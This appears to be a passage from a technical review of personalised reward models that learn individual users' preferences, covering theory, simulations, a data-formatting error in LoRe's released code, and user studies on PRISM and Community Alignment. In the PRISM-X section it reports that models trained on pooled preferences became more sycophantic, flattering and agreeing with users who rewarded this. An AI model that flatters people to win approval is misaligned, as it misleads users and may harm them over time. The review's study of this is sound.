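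The argument also assumes exact rewards. With finite data, errors in the raters' rewards become larger errors in the features. Ada and Ben's weights on warmth are only 0.5, so a typical error of 0.1 in their rewards can mean an error of 0.2 in the warmth feature, and Cleo's reward depends mostly on warmth. Bounded regret guarantees only the right top response for the people on the list, so it doesn't remove this problem. Cleo may need accurate scores for responses that neither Ada nor Ben would ever rank first. She also has to supply enough labels to fit her own weights, and Kang's theorems don't address how many that takes.

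### A simulation with ten users

Kang tests the theory on ten simulated users whose rewards depend on ten hidden features. Each user has 100 possible requests and 100 candidate responses. The greedy learner ran for 400,000 rounds, once at each of three settings for how strongly it favoured high-scoring responses.

Total regret rose early and then almost stopped growing. In one run it reached 37,805 by round 102,781 and never increased again. In another it grew from 40,630 at round 200,000 to 40,902 at round 400,000, with the last mistake at round 379,720. Both runs fit the prediction that regret is bounded, though Kang presents them only as a qualitative check.

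Kang reports a diagnostic of 17.46 to show that the users were diverse enough. The diagnostic takes the tenth of cases in which the best response leads the second-best by the least, and measures how much the users' weights vary along the differences in features between the two responses. The result is the trace of a product of two matrices, which adds up the variation over all directions.

The total can be positive even if users don't vary in every direction. For example, it is positive when users differ in their taste for detail but share the same taste for warmth. The simulation had ten users and ten dimensions. The diagnostic subtracts the average user's weights before measuring variation, and ten users can vary around their average in at most nine directions. So at least one direction had no variation, even though the diagnostic was 17.46.

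An appendix reports that the smallest eigenvalue of G, computed without removing the average, was 3.05, so the weights had full rank. Further runs on fixed datasets show that the two measures behave differently as the number of users grows. These runs used smaller weights, so their values are comparable only with each other.

| Users | Smallest eigenvalue of G | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
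| 50 | 13.1 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 22.8 | 1.55 |

Going from 10 to 50 users raised the smallest eigenvalue more than a hundredfold but only about doubled the diagnostic. Ten random users are just enough to span ten dimensions, and they usually leave one direction barely covered. Someone whose tastes lie mostly along that direction would gain far more from the extra users than the diagnostic indicates.

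Neither the paper nor its appendices report a run that leaves a direction uncovered, so the simulation can't show what a lack of diversity does. Every run also measures regret on the same users whose choices trained the model. A direct test of transfer would train on users who ignore one feature, add a user who cares about it, and compare the result with that of training on users who cover every feature.

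### More values are not more people

Another result appears to show how much data is needed to train on a diverse population. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

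Their "diversity" is the number of values, K, that one model has to learn at once. Each value is a trait or topic, such as being averse to risk, and has two clusters of examples, one that expresses the trait and one that contradicts it. With Q examples in each cluster, their bound on the error for new examples is

2KQ² · e^(−Q/45)

For ten values, they calculate that the error is close to zero once Q exceeds 875. Keeping the bound below 0.05 takes about 880 examples per cluster for 10 values and about 995 for 100 values. The number needed per cluster grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, while the total number of examples rises from about 17,600 to 199,000, slightly faster than the number of values.

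These totals are not usable as targets for data collection. The theorem holds only with a certain probability, and with ten values, the main text's version puts that probability at zero until each cluster has about 160,000 examples. Its definition of error is also unusual, because an example counts as correct if training has moved the odds in the right direction, even if the model still favours the rejected response. With β at 1, a model that began more than three times as likely to give the rejected response as the preferred one would still favour the rejected response at the end of the analysed training.

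K is not the number of people either. Every example in a cluster has the same preferred answer, so the theory cannot represent two people who judge the same statement in opposite ways. The model also learns little about one value from training on another. Im and Li assume that, apart from a component common to all examples, each value has its own direction in the model's internal representation, at right angles to the rest. Adding a value makes the learning problem larger without producing better features for later values, the benefit task diversity is supposed to bring.

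Im and Li's experiments follow the same design. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas from an Anthropic dataset in which the model judges whether a statement is something it would say. Over the same number of training steps, the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones more slowly when there were more personas. In three models, test error rose almost linearly with the number of personas. The test statements were new, but they came from the personas used in training. Im and Li leave test data that differ from the training data to future work.

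## Do simulated new users benefit?

Kang's simulation tested only users who had supplied training data. Barreto and colleagues instead trained on one set of simulated users and tested on another. Their reward-feature model is a version of the factored reward that learns its features from raters' choices.

### Learn the features from many raters, then fit one person

The method has three steps.

1. Take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which would output a single reward, with d outputs. These are the shared features φ(x, y).
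2. Give every rater a list of d weights. For each comparison, look up the rater's weights w by the rater's identifier and predict the choice as σ(w · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))). Adjust the features and the weights together to lower the Bradley-Terry penalty. Every label changes the same features, but only its own rater's weights.
3. Freeze the features and fit a new user's weights by logistic regression on the difference in features within each pair they have judged.

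Cleo, the new user with weights (0.2, 1) on detail and warmth, illustrates the last step. Cleo prefers the short, friendly response B to the long, technical response A, and the features of B minus those of A are (−2, 1). If fitting starts from (0, 0) and takes one gradient step of size 1 per choice, the weights move to (−1, 0.5). The weight on detail is wrongly negative because a dislike of detail and a taste for warmth would both explain this choice. Cleo then prefers the warm, detailed response C to B. The features of C minus those of B are (2, 1), so the weights move to (0.64, 1.32), and both now have the right sign.

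With the features frozen, the penalty is a convex function of the weights, so fitting can't get stuck in a false minimum. Choosing the number of features, d, is harder. The model can't represent the raters' preferences if d is too small, but if d is too large, training can produce what amounts to a separate reward model for each rater, little of which applies to a new user.

### Users with thirteen likes and dislikes

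The texts came from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs in the version used here. The language model was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small model from Google DeepMind. Barreto and colleagues replaced the dataset's own labels with the choices of simulated users, who like or dislike each of 13 properties. A user adds up a response's values for the properties they like, subtracts its values for the ones they dislike, and always picks the response with the higher total. This allows 2^13, or 8,192, different users. The reward-feature model received the texts, the choices and the raters' identifiers, but not the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features.

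The standard setting had 60 raters, and each user liked each property with probability 0.7. Each rater supplied about 3,200 labels during training. The table gives accuracy on the test pairs for 500 new users when the model learned 32 features.

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
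| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model scored 62.6% in the same setting without any choices from the new users. Personalisation was therefore less accurate than the pooled model with up to five choices and clearly more accurate with ten or more. The point where it overtakes the pooled model is hard to place more exactly, because accuracy rose by only 1.4 points between three and five choices and then by 12 points between five and ten. The estimate for 30 choices is also imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of about ±8 points.

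Poor results from very few choices are partly unavoidable. Each choice can at best halve the number of users who fit the evidence, so identifying one of 8,192 equally likely users takes at least 13 choices, even with perfect features. But a model that started from the raters' average weights could still use that average when it had few choices from a new user.

### More raters and more disagreement

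Accuracy for new users rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100. Accuracy for the raters tended to fall, since the model had to fit more people at once. A developer who tested only on known raters would have wrongly concluded that the larger pool was worse for new users.

This trend does not isolate the effect of variety. Barreto and colleagues extended training in proportion to the number of raters to keep the number of labels per rater about the same, so 100 raters supplied five times as many labels as 20. Even 20 random raters also almost always cover all 13 directions, though some only thinly. The extra raters improved coverage of directions that were already present, so the experiment can't show what happens when a direction is missing.

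Disagreement among users hurt the pooled model much more than the reward-feature model. When users like each property with probability 0.5, every pair of responses splits the population evenly, so no pooled model can beat chance for the average new user. With at least 32 learned features, the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly changed as disagreement increased. This fits the theory of task diversity, because disagreement gives the model better coverage. For a large pool of raters who like each property with probability p, the average squared weight in the least covered direction is 4p(1 − p), which rises from 0.36 when p is 0.9 to 0.84 when p is 0.7 and 1 when p is 0.5.

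A claim about diversity needs a comparison between groups of raters of equal size, and a further test comes close to one. It kept 60 raters and held the new users' probability of liking a property at 0.65, while varying the raters' probability. Both models did worse when the two probabilities differed, but the pooled model's performance dropped far more. Its drop grew as the raters approached an even split, while the reward-feature model's did not. The new users shared a mild liking for every property, which a pooled model can learn only from raters who share it. Raters who split evenly have no common preference for the model to learn, but their choices still reveal the features. In this simulation, more disagreement among raters made common preferences transfer less well, without doing similar harm to the ability to fit an individual. It didn't improve that ability either, compared with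 raters who matched the new users.

Better predictions also led to better responses. Barreto and colleagues used two larger Gemma models to generate 40 responses to each test prompt, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. After 30 choices from a user, the reward-feature model's pick beat the pooled model's more often than it lost, judged by that user's likes and dislikes. Its lead grew with the number of responses to choose from.

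### Why it mattered who gave each label

Barreto and colleagues tested whether personalisation would work just as well with the pooled model's features. They froze all of the pooled model except its last layer and fitted a new last layer to ten choices from each new user. All the models in this comparison used the same 60 raters.

| Model | Did feature training use rater identity? | Choices from each new user | Accuracy |
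|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | No | 0 | 62.6% |
| Pooled features, new last layer | No | 10 | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model | Yes | 10 | 70.5% |

Ten choices added almost nothing to features that the model had learned without knowing who gave each label. The way the users were simulated may explain this. Each user had a 0.7 chance of liking each property, so the average user's weight is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on all 13. A pooled model can fit that average with a single feature, the sum of the properties, and gains nothing by representing them separately. If the properties were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this feature would predict a new user's choices about 64% of the time. The pooled model's 62.6% is close to that, so its main problem was that it treated everyone alike, and more training on pooled labels would have helped little.

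Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater identity can't capture the variation between users. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the two models also differ in how many inputs their last layer takes: 1,024 for the pooled model and 32 for the reward-feature model. Even if the pooled features do capture that variation, ten choices may have been too few to find the right combination of 1,024 features. Compressing the pooled features to 32 before fitting would separate the two explanations.

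Freezing the features also seems to matter. Another method, which refitted several shared layers along with the new users' weights, scored 55% or less with ten choices per user and at most 57% with a hundred. Barreto and colleagues attribute this to fitting so many parameters from so few choices.

### Reward models in place of people

In a second set of experiments, the users were reward models that other developers had trained on human preference data. Eight of them judged the UltraFeedback pairs, and ten judged pairs from the PersonalLLM dataset. In each round, one reward model served as the new user and the others served as the raters. After 50 choices, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both the pooled model and the pooled features with a new last layer in most cases.

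These tastes came from people's judgements rather than a formula based on 13 properties, which makes the test more realistic. But each reward model averages over many people, so the models agreed on most pairs. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority.

That filter puts the pooled model at a disadvantage. With eight reward models, only pairs with a 5–3 or 4–4 split remain. On a 4–4 pair, the seven raters split 4–3 against the model that plays the new user, so a pooled model that perfectly learned the raters' majority would be wrong every time. On 5–3 pairs, it would be right five times out of eight. A personalised model can learn from the 50 choices to give the majority less weight, or even to predict the opposite. The gain on these contested pairs is therefore a poor estimate of the gain on ordinary ones.

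Barreto and colleagues conjecture that real individuals would show a larger gain, because averaging has smoothed out some of their differences. But individuals are less consistent than a reward model, which always gives the same answer to the same question, and that would make the gain smaller.

### Ideal points and prototypes

*PAL* instead builds on the ideal-point model of preference, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In this model, each person has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers whichever response is closer to it. Someone whose ideal summary has 50 words would choose a 60-word summary over one with 100 words or one with 20, and a single weight on length can't produce both choices.

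The ideal-point model still has the form of a factored reward. If f is a response's list of features and a is the user's ideal point, the reward is minus the squared distance between them:

−‖f − a‖² = −‖f‖² + 2a · f − ‖a‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. That leaves 2a · f, which combines the features with weights specific to each user, and −‖f‖², an extra feature that everyone weights equally.

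To reduce what a new user has to supply, the method learns K prototypes from all the raters and treats each person as a mixture of them, with non-negative shares that add up to one. With two prototypes, a single number is therefore enough to describe a new user. PAL-A uses prototype ideal points. PAL-B uses prototypes that depend on the prompt and measures how well a response aligns with them, so a user's preferences can vary from one prompt to another.

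For a linear form of PAL-A, the paper bounds the excess error for new users from the raters' population. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

where N is the number of raters, m is the number of choices from each person, and D is the number of dimensions in the language model's representation of a text. The second term explains why a few choices could be enough when K is small. The first term falls only with more raters, as in the result of Maurer and colleagues, and it falls slowly. For D = 500 and K = 2, it drops below 1 only with more than 252,000 raters.

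### Were the Reddit users' tastes real?

The experiment on summaries of Reddit posts used real summaries and workers but constructed preferences. The training data came from an existing dataset that had divided the ten most active workers into a majority who prefer longer summaries and a minority who prefer shorter ones. For new users, the researchers took 31 other workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match, so these workers' actual opinions had no effect on the results.

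| Model | Known raters | New users, 10 choices | New users, 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, language model trained | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| PAL-A, language model trained | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| PAL-B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.8% |

The best version did almost as well for new users as for known raters, and seeing 100 of a new user's choices instead of 10 hardly helped, because there was only one thing to learn about each person. A program that counted words could learn it from a single choice. PAL-A lost about 16 points on new users, even though they had the same two tastes as the raters, and seeing more choices did not recover the lost points.

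*PAL* reports that its model scored 36 points higher for new users than an earlier personalised method, which scored 55%. The earlier method gives every new user the same generic profile, so it had seen none of the user's choices, whereas PAL's model had seen ten. The earlier method and a pooled model, which also scored 55%, were both weak baselines, since always predicting the longer summary would be right about 70% of the time.

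### What the simulations build in

Barreto and colleagues' simulated users add up weighted properties, just as the reward-feature model does. Unlike real people, they never make a mistake or change their minds. They also care equally strongly about all 13 properties, so a new user can't care about a property that none of the raters cared about.

These properties, such as the proportion of vowels, are unlike most reasons for preferring an answer. Given ten of a user's choices in the prompt, two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, predicted the user's other choices no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their own standards of quality, which have little to do with such properties. Learning these preferences from scratch is a demanding test of the method, but it gives little indication of how many choices a real person would need to make.

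New users also follow the same rule as the raters. Even when Barreto and colleagues changed the proportions, the new users liked and disliked the same 13 properties. In the Reddit simulation, each new user had one of the raters' two tastes. In a separate simulation, *PAL* treated every user as a mixture of its prototypes, and after about 40 choices, accuracy for new users was close to that for known raters. According to the paper, the method won't generalise to someone who falls outside the range of possible mixtures. If both prototypes represent a preference for formal answers, no mixture of them describes a person who wants slang, however many choices that person makes.

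Researchers construct tastes for simulated users partly because existing datasets contain little disagreement. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images, more than one person judged 12,487 of the pairs, and they disagreed on only 701. The original Reddit project gave its workers a strict rubric and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. *PAL* argues that data collected under such rules reflects the rubric instead of the workers' own preferences, which leaves a personalised model with little to learn.

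## Do real new users benefit?

Two larger datasets record what people preferred when they had no rubric to follow. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models in late 2023: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about a controversy. Some held fewer, so the dataset contains 8,011 conversations. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn. Participants rated 27,172 turns, or about 18 each.

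*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. (The 15,000 people in the same paper took part in a separate survey.) At each turn, a person chose one of four responses that a single model had written to express different values. For more than 2,500 of these sets, at least ten people judged the same four responses. PRISM participants each wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same responses, which makes it harder to separate a person's tastes from the topics they raised.

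The number of choices counted per person depends on how researchers turn ratings into pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) counts 57,900 pairs from 1,400 PRISM participants, or about 41 each, and 137,000 pairs from 770 people in an English subset of Community Alignment, or about 178 each. *EXACT* (2026) counts only about 19.5 comparisons per PRISM participant. Pairs from the same turn also overlap, since a single choice of one response out of four produces three pairs.

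### A ten-point gain for new users

LoRe, a method by Bose and colleagues, uses an existing reward model, kept frozen, to turn each response into a list of 4,096 numbers. It then learns between 2 and 50 basic rewards, each a weighted sum of these numbers. Each user has their own weights for combining the basic rewards.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three kinds of new user. The simulated users' preferences were mixtures of ten reward models. The Reddit users were 20 workers who had compared summaries, and their own choices served as the labels. The PRISM users were 643 participants, with another 643 as raters.

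| New users | Choices from each | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 simulated, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 Reddit workers | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 PRISM participants | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The Reddit row comes from training on 150 choices per rater. With 100 per rater, the pooled model scored 60.0% and LoRe 66.2%, so the extra 50 choices cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4. Each rater had about 2,000 choices available for training, and a pooled model that used them all might have closed the rest of the gap.

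The PRISM result was the most impressive and the oddest. LoRe appeared to gain ten points from fewer than four choices per real person, and it was exactly as accurate for new users as for its own raters. In the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, personalisation needed about ten choices per person to overtake a pooled model, even though the simulated users never made mistakes.

### A formatting error in the data

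Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the data-preparation code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred response from its punctuation, and the test data contained the same clue.

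Once both responses had the same format, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model. Eldagla and colleagues don't name the dataset beside these figures, but it is almost certainly PRISM, because the off-the-shelf model scores 59.0% on PRISM and about 64% on Community Alignment, and because they had to reprocess PRISM after the error. They report that Bose and colleagues told them in private correspondence that the preprocessing explained the difference from the published accuracies.

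They corrected a second error. LoRe can pull its basic rewards towards the direction the original reward model uses for scoring, but the released code had loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of that direction. This made both the pull and the off-the-shelf baseline wrong.

The formatting error does not fully explain the published figures. Bose and colleagues reported 71% on PRISM, not 98%, and their pooled model scored 61%, though it could have learned to spot the brackets just as easily. But the ten-point gain is no longer usable evidence that new PRISM users benefit, because LoRe did not beat the off-the-shelf model on corrected data. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the Reddit or simulated experiments.

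Later work may need the same check, because any paper that reused the faulty preprocessing would also have inflated accuracies. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another way to adapt reward models to new users, filters PRISM and the Reddit data and splits the users in half, as earlier work did.

### Sixty new users

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation. It penalises large values of each term separately, which discourages memorisation of the training choices. On Community Alignment, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but 61% on held-out pairs, while Reward Basis Decomposition reached 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on held-out pairs.

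To test the model on new users, they fitted it to 140 people from Community Alignment, then froze the features and the population term and fitted only the personal deviation for 60 others. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column includes the spread between runs.

| Choices from each new user | Off-the-shelf model | Population direction alone | With personal deviation | Effect of the deviation (points) |
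|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

For new users, the population direction alone improved on the off-the-shelf model by 2.9 points, about the same gain as for the people whose choices had trained it. Fitting to the individual never helped. Doing so with five choices lowered performance by 1.24 points, but results varied by about that much between runs, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that there was no benefit.

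Another check gives stronger evidence that shared preferences transfer within a population. Eldagla and colleagues took 941 people with at least 100 pairs each, split them in half and fitted a population direction to each half. The direction from one half predicted the other half's held-out choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Learning from different people in the same population therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

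Neither result shows that variety among the raters produced the benefit. Both groups of raters came from the same broad pool, and no model was trained on a narrower pool of equal size for comparison. Some of the 2.9 points may also come from adapting to the dataset's prompts and responses rather than to its raters.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

A method may find no personal preferences because it is bad at detecting them. Here, the penalty on personal deviations could have suppressed them, but removing it entirely made no measurable difference to accuracy for known users. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 pairs made no measurable difference either.

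Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether the method would recover preferences they had planted. In the first control, 60 simulated personas judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and on 37% of the distinct pairs at least two personas disagreed. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while directions fitted to each persona predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a persona's own direction predicted its choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another persona's direction did. For real people in PRISM and Community Alignment, that difference was about zero.

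The second control used real PRISM responses. The researchers chose a direction in the 4,096 numbers describing each response, removed any existing preference along it, and planted opposite preferences in two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preferences to 83% with them. So 15 pairs can be enough to find a strong personal preference.

But the planted preference was very strong. The weaker of the two reported signals shifted the difference between two responses by half the typical length of such a difference. A typical difference has a component of only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as the usual variation along that direction. Recovering it is weak evidence that the method would detect a real person's mild preference for, say, formal answers.

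Eldagla and colleagues also limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data with this representation. They write that weaker or differently encoded individual preferences may still exist. They tested one underlying reward model and two datasets. Even in the first control, where the personas differed by design, the method matched only about half of them to the right direction.

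The choice of reward model could matter a great deal, because its 4,096 numbers were frozen and the new features could only be weighted sums of them. If the original training left out a way in which people differ, data from the PRISM or Community Alignment raters could not restore it.

### Pooled models on the same new users

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, so their comparison doesn't depend on the same frozen features. They compared several personalised methods with a pooled model on PRISM, with 1,232 raters and 139 new users, and on a Reddit dataset, with 10 raters and 31 new users. The methods included LoRe, PAL, PReF (the method of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*) and VPL, which infers a compact code for each user from their choices.

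| Model | New PRISM users | New Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.5% | 73.7% |
| PReF | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| PAL | 62.5% | 87.0% |
| VPL | 60.3% | 68.7% |
| LoRe | 56.5% | 82.6% |

The PRISM figures use every test choice by the new users. The figures in the paper's main text are higher, including 77.9% for the pooled model and 74.3% for PReF, but they use only one test choice per person, 139 in total. The pooled model ranked first in both sets of figures.

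On Reddit, two personalised methods won easily, but this is probably not evidence about real tastes. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, and the numbers of raters and new users match those in the *PAL* experiment. That experiment assigned each new worker a taste for longer or shorter summaries, which gives personalisation a large advantage. On PRISM, where people expressed their own preferences, that advantage disappeared.

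The PRISM comparison has limits too. The reward models had only about half a billion parameters, and each new user supplied only 14.5 pairs on average, including those reserved for testing. Rezk and colleagues also changed PReF so that it could score a single response instead of a pair. The pooled baseline's score depended on its design. A second version, which averaged the reward over all the words of a response, scored 59.2%, below three of the personalised methods in the table. A comparison with only that version could have made personalisation look successful.

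Sharing features across people still seems better than learning each person from scratch. *EXACT* includes a baseline that trains a separate reward adapter (a small set of added parameters) on each PRISM user's own comparisons. With about 20 comparisons per user, its accuracy was 55%, 59% and 50% on three language models, where chance is 50%. But the results from Rezk and colleagues suggest that a new PRISM user benefits from other people's data mostly through a better shared reward.

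Some newer methods reportedly work better for new users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents a person's tastes as a probability distribution to account for uncertainty about them. The paper reports higher accuracy than LoRe and PReF on the Reddit data, even with a single choice from each new user. One choice can reveal very little about an individual, so much of the improvement may come from a better starting guess about people in general. Comparing the method's accuracy before and after it sees that choice would show how much the choice itself contributes.

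### Does better prediction produce better responses?

Because users see responses rather than reward scores, Rezk and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to better writing. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the language model proposes likely next words or word fragments and the reward model's score influences the choice among them. This avoids training a separate language model for every user.

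The first test was whether the combined score still ranked people's preferred responses above the rejected ones. A reward model's accuracy on its own didn't predict well how it would do on this test. On PRISM, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.17 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that both put the methods in the same order. VPL was less accurate than the pooled model on its own, but did about as well when each was guiding a language model.

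To judge new text, they built a dataset in which the users are researchers and the right answer is the title the researcher gave a paper. The model writes a title from the paper's abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. Training included 485 researchers, and another 126 were new. The results below come from the largest language model, which has 7 billion parameters.

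| Method | Accuracy at ranking titles | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 |

LoRe and the pooled model differed by almost 20 points in ranking accuracy but produced equally good titles. A version of LoRe that ranked as well as the pooled model produced worse titles on average, though its results varied widely between runs.

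The dataset tests more than personal style. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so a model can often choose correctly by matching the title to the abstract, without using any information about the author. This favours the pooled model in the ranking test. Word-overlap scores also fail to reward a title that captures an author's style in different words.

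The link between prediction and writing may be weak only when a reward model is used this way. Guidance requires the reward model to score unfinished sentences, which these models did not learn to do well. In the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, the reward model chose among complete responses, and better predictions led to better choices. Rezk and colleagues consider that approach too slow for personalised writing. When they put examples of a researcher's past preferences into the language model's prompt, the overlap rose to 48.9.

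### Letting people judge the responses

The most direct test is to let people use the resulting models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back about two years later, and 530 from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an off-the-shelf Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Another was trained further with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. A third had similar training but also learned a short personal input for each participant. The last received a description of the participant in its prompt.

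After the conversations, participants rated the models from 0 to 100. The pooled model scored 4.3 points above the off-the-shelf one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it, so training on pooled preferences accounted for about three quarters of the personalised model's gain. The difference of about 1.5 points between the pooled and personalised models was statistically significant, but participants did not rank the personalised model first significantly more often than the pooled one. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the off-the-shelf model.

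These participants were raters whose own earlier choices had trained the personalised model, so it should work better for them than for a new user, who would receive only a generic input in place of a personal one. The small gain from personalisation therefore probably overstates what a new user could expect. The larger pooled gain would need a separate test on people who had given no feedback.

Part of the pooled gain came from longer answers. The two models trained on PRISM wrote opening responses about 71 characters longer than those of the other two, and people tended to choose longer responses. Adjusting for length shrank the pooled model's advantage more than the personalised model's. An automated grader also found the trained models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, but Kirk and colleagues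 warn that they may harm users in the long run, so even a shared preference that transfers perfectly can be a bad target for training.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users held their own conversations and ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real people. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Real people gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in 69% of trials. Simulated users like these can show which model is more popular, but they are poor at showing whether a model suits a particular person.

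### What the pooled model learns, and whom it misses

A pooled model can also predict new users' choices for reasons that have little to do with values. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a reward model 25 times on different random sets of users, to test every pair of responses on models that had not been trained on data from the user who judged it. On PRISM, the strongest influence on the predictions was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the more popular language models, and they often predicted wrongly when a new user preferred a response from an unpopular one.

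This kind of learning works for a new PRISM participant, who compares responses from the same 21 models, but it may not work elsewhere. Eldagla and colleagues used the population direction they had fitted to PRISM to predict choices in Community Alignment. It scored 59.8%, compared with 63.6% for the off-the-shelf model and 70.5% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. It still beat chance, so some of what it had learned carried over, but it lost its advantage over the off-the-shelf model. Both the people and the responses had changed, so we can't tell which caused the loss. In Community Alignment, one model writes all the responses at each turn, so recognising popular models would no longer help.

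Verhoeven and colleagues found a different weakness on Community Alignment, where the reward models did markedly worse on unseen choices by people whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less education. Their English and topics did not differ noticeably from other people's. The researchers chose the training sets at random, so most sets would have included others from the same group. Training on people like a new user was therefore not enough to make the pooled model as accurate for that user as for others.

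## Can a model learn to adapt from examples in its prompt?

The factored methods fit a new user's weights in a separate calculation. A model can also learn to adapt to a new user from examples in its prompt. Given a few of the person's past choices and a new pair of responses, it predicts which response that person would prefer, without any change to its parameters. This is in-context learning, the ability of a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to learn a task from examples in its input.

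Prompting an ordinary language model this way may not be enough, since the two 2024 models that Barreto and colleagues prompted with simulated users' choices did no better than chance. Researchers therefore train models to adapt from examples. At each training step, they pick one person, show the model some of that person's choices, and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the person's other choices better. The model sees many people, so it has to use the examples to tell them apart. Training also follows the same procedure as later use, as it must for Barreto and colleagues' bound to cover new users.

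### Predicting how a group answers a survey

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) applies this idea to opinion surveys. A frozen language model turns each question and answer option into a list of numbers. A small transformer reads these lists along with the share of a group that chose each option, then predicts the shares for other questions. The transformer isn't given the order of the examples, so shuffling them doesn't change the prediction.

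The data covered 500 contentious questions for 22 demographic groups in the United States and 2,554 questions for 14 countries. The researchers trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. The table gives alignment scores, where 1 means the predicted shares match the real ones exactly. The two columns use different measures of distance, so scores can't be compared across columns.

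| Share of groups used in training | US groups | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.798 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.820 |
| 80% | 0.946 | 0.799 |

(The paper's caption for the last column names both datasets, but the scores match only the countries, since the US scores appear elsewhere with different values.)

The US score rose as the number of training groups went from about 9 to about 18, while the score for countries rose and then fell. Even the US result is weak evidence that diversity helps, because adding groups also added training data and each split was tested on different groups, with only about four left for testing when 80% were used for training.

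Averaged over two language models and the three splits, the method scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on US groups and 8.4% higher on countries. But all groups answer the same questions, so the transformer can learn from the training groups how people usually answer each one. Zhao and colleagues report no baseline that simply gives a new group the average answer of the training groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from adaptation. Some of it probably does, since fewer than ten example questions raised the score in a test on Nigeria.

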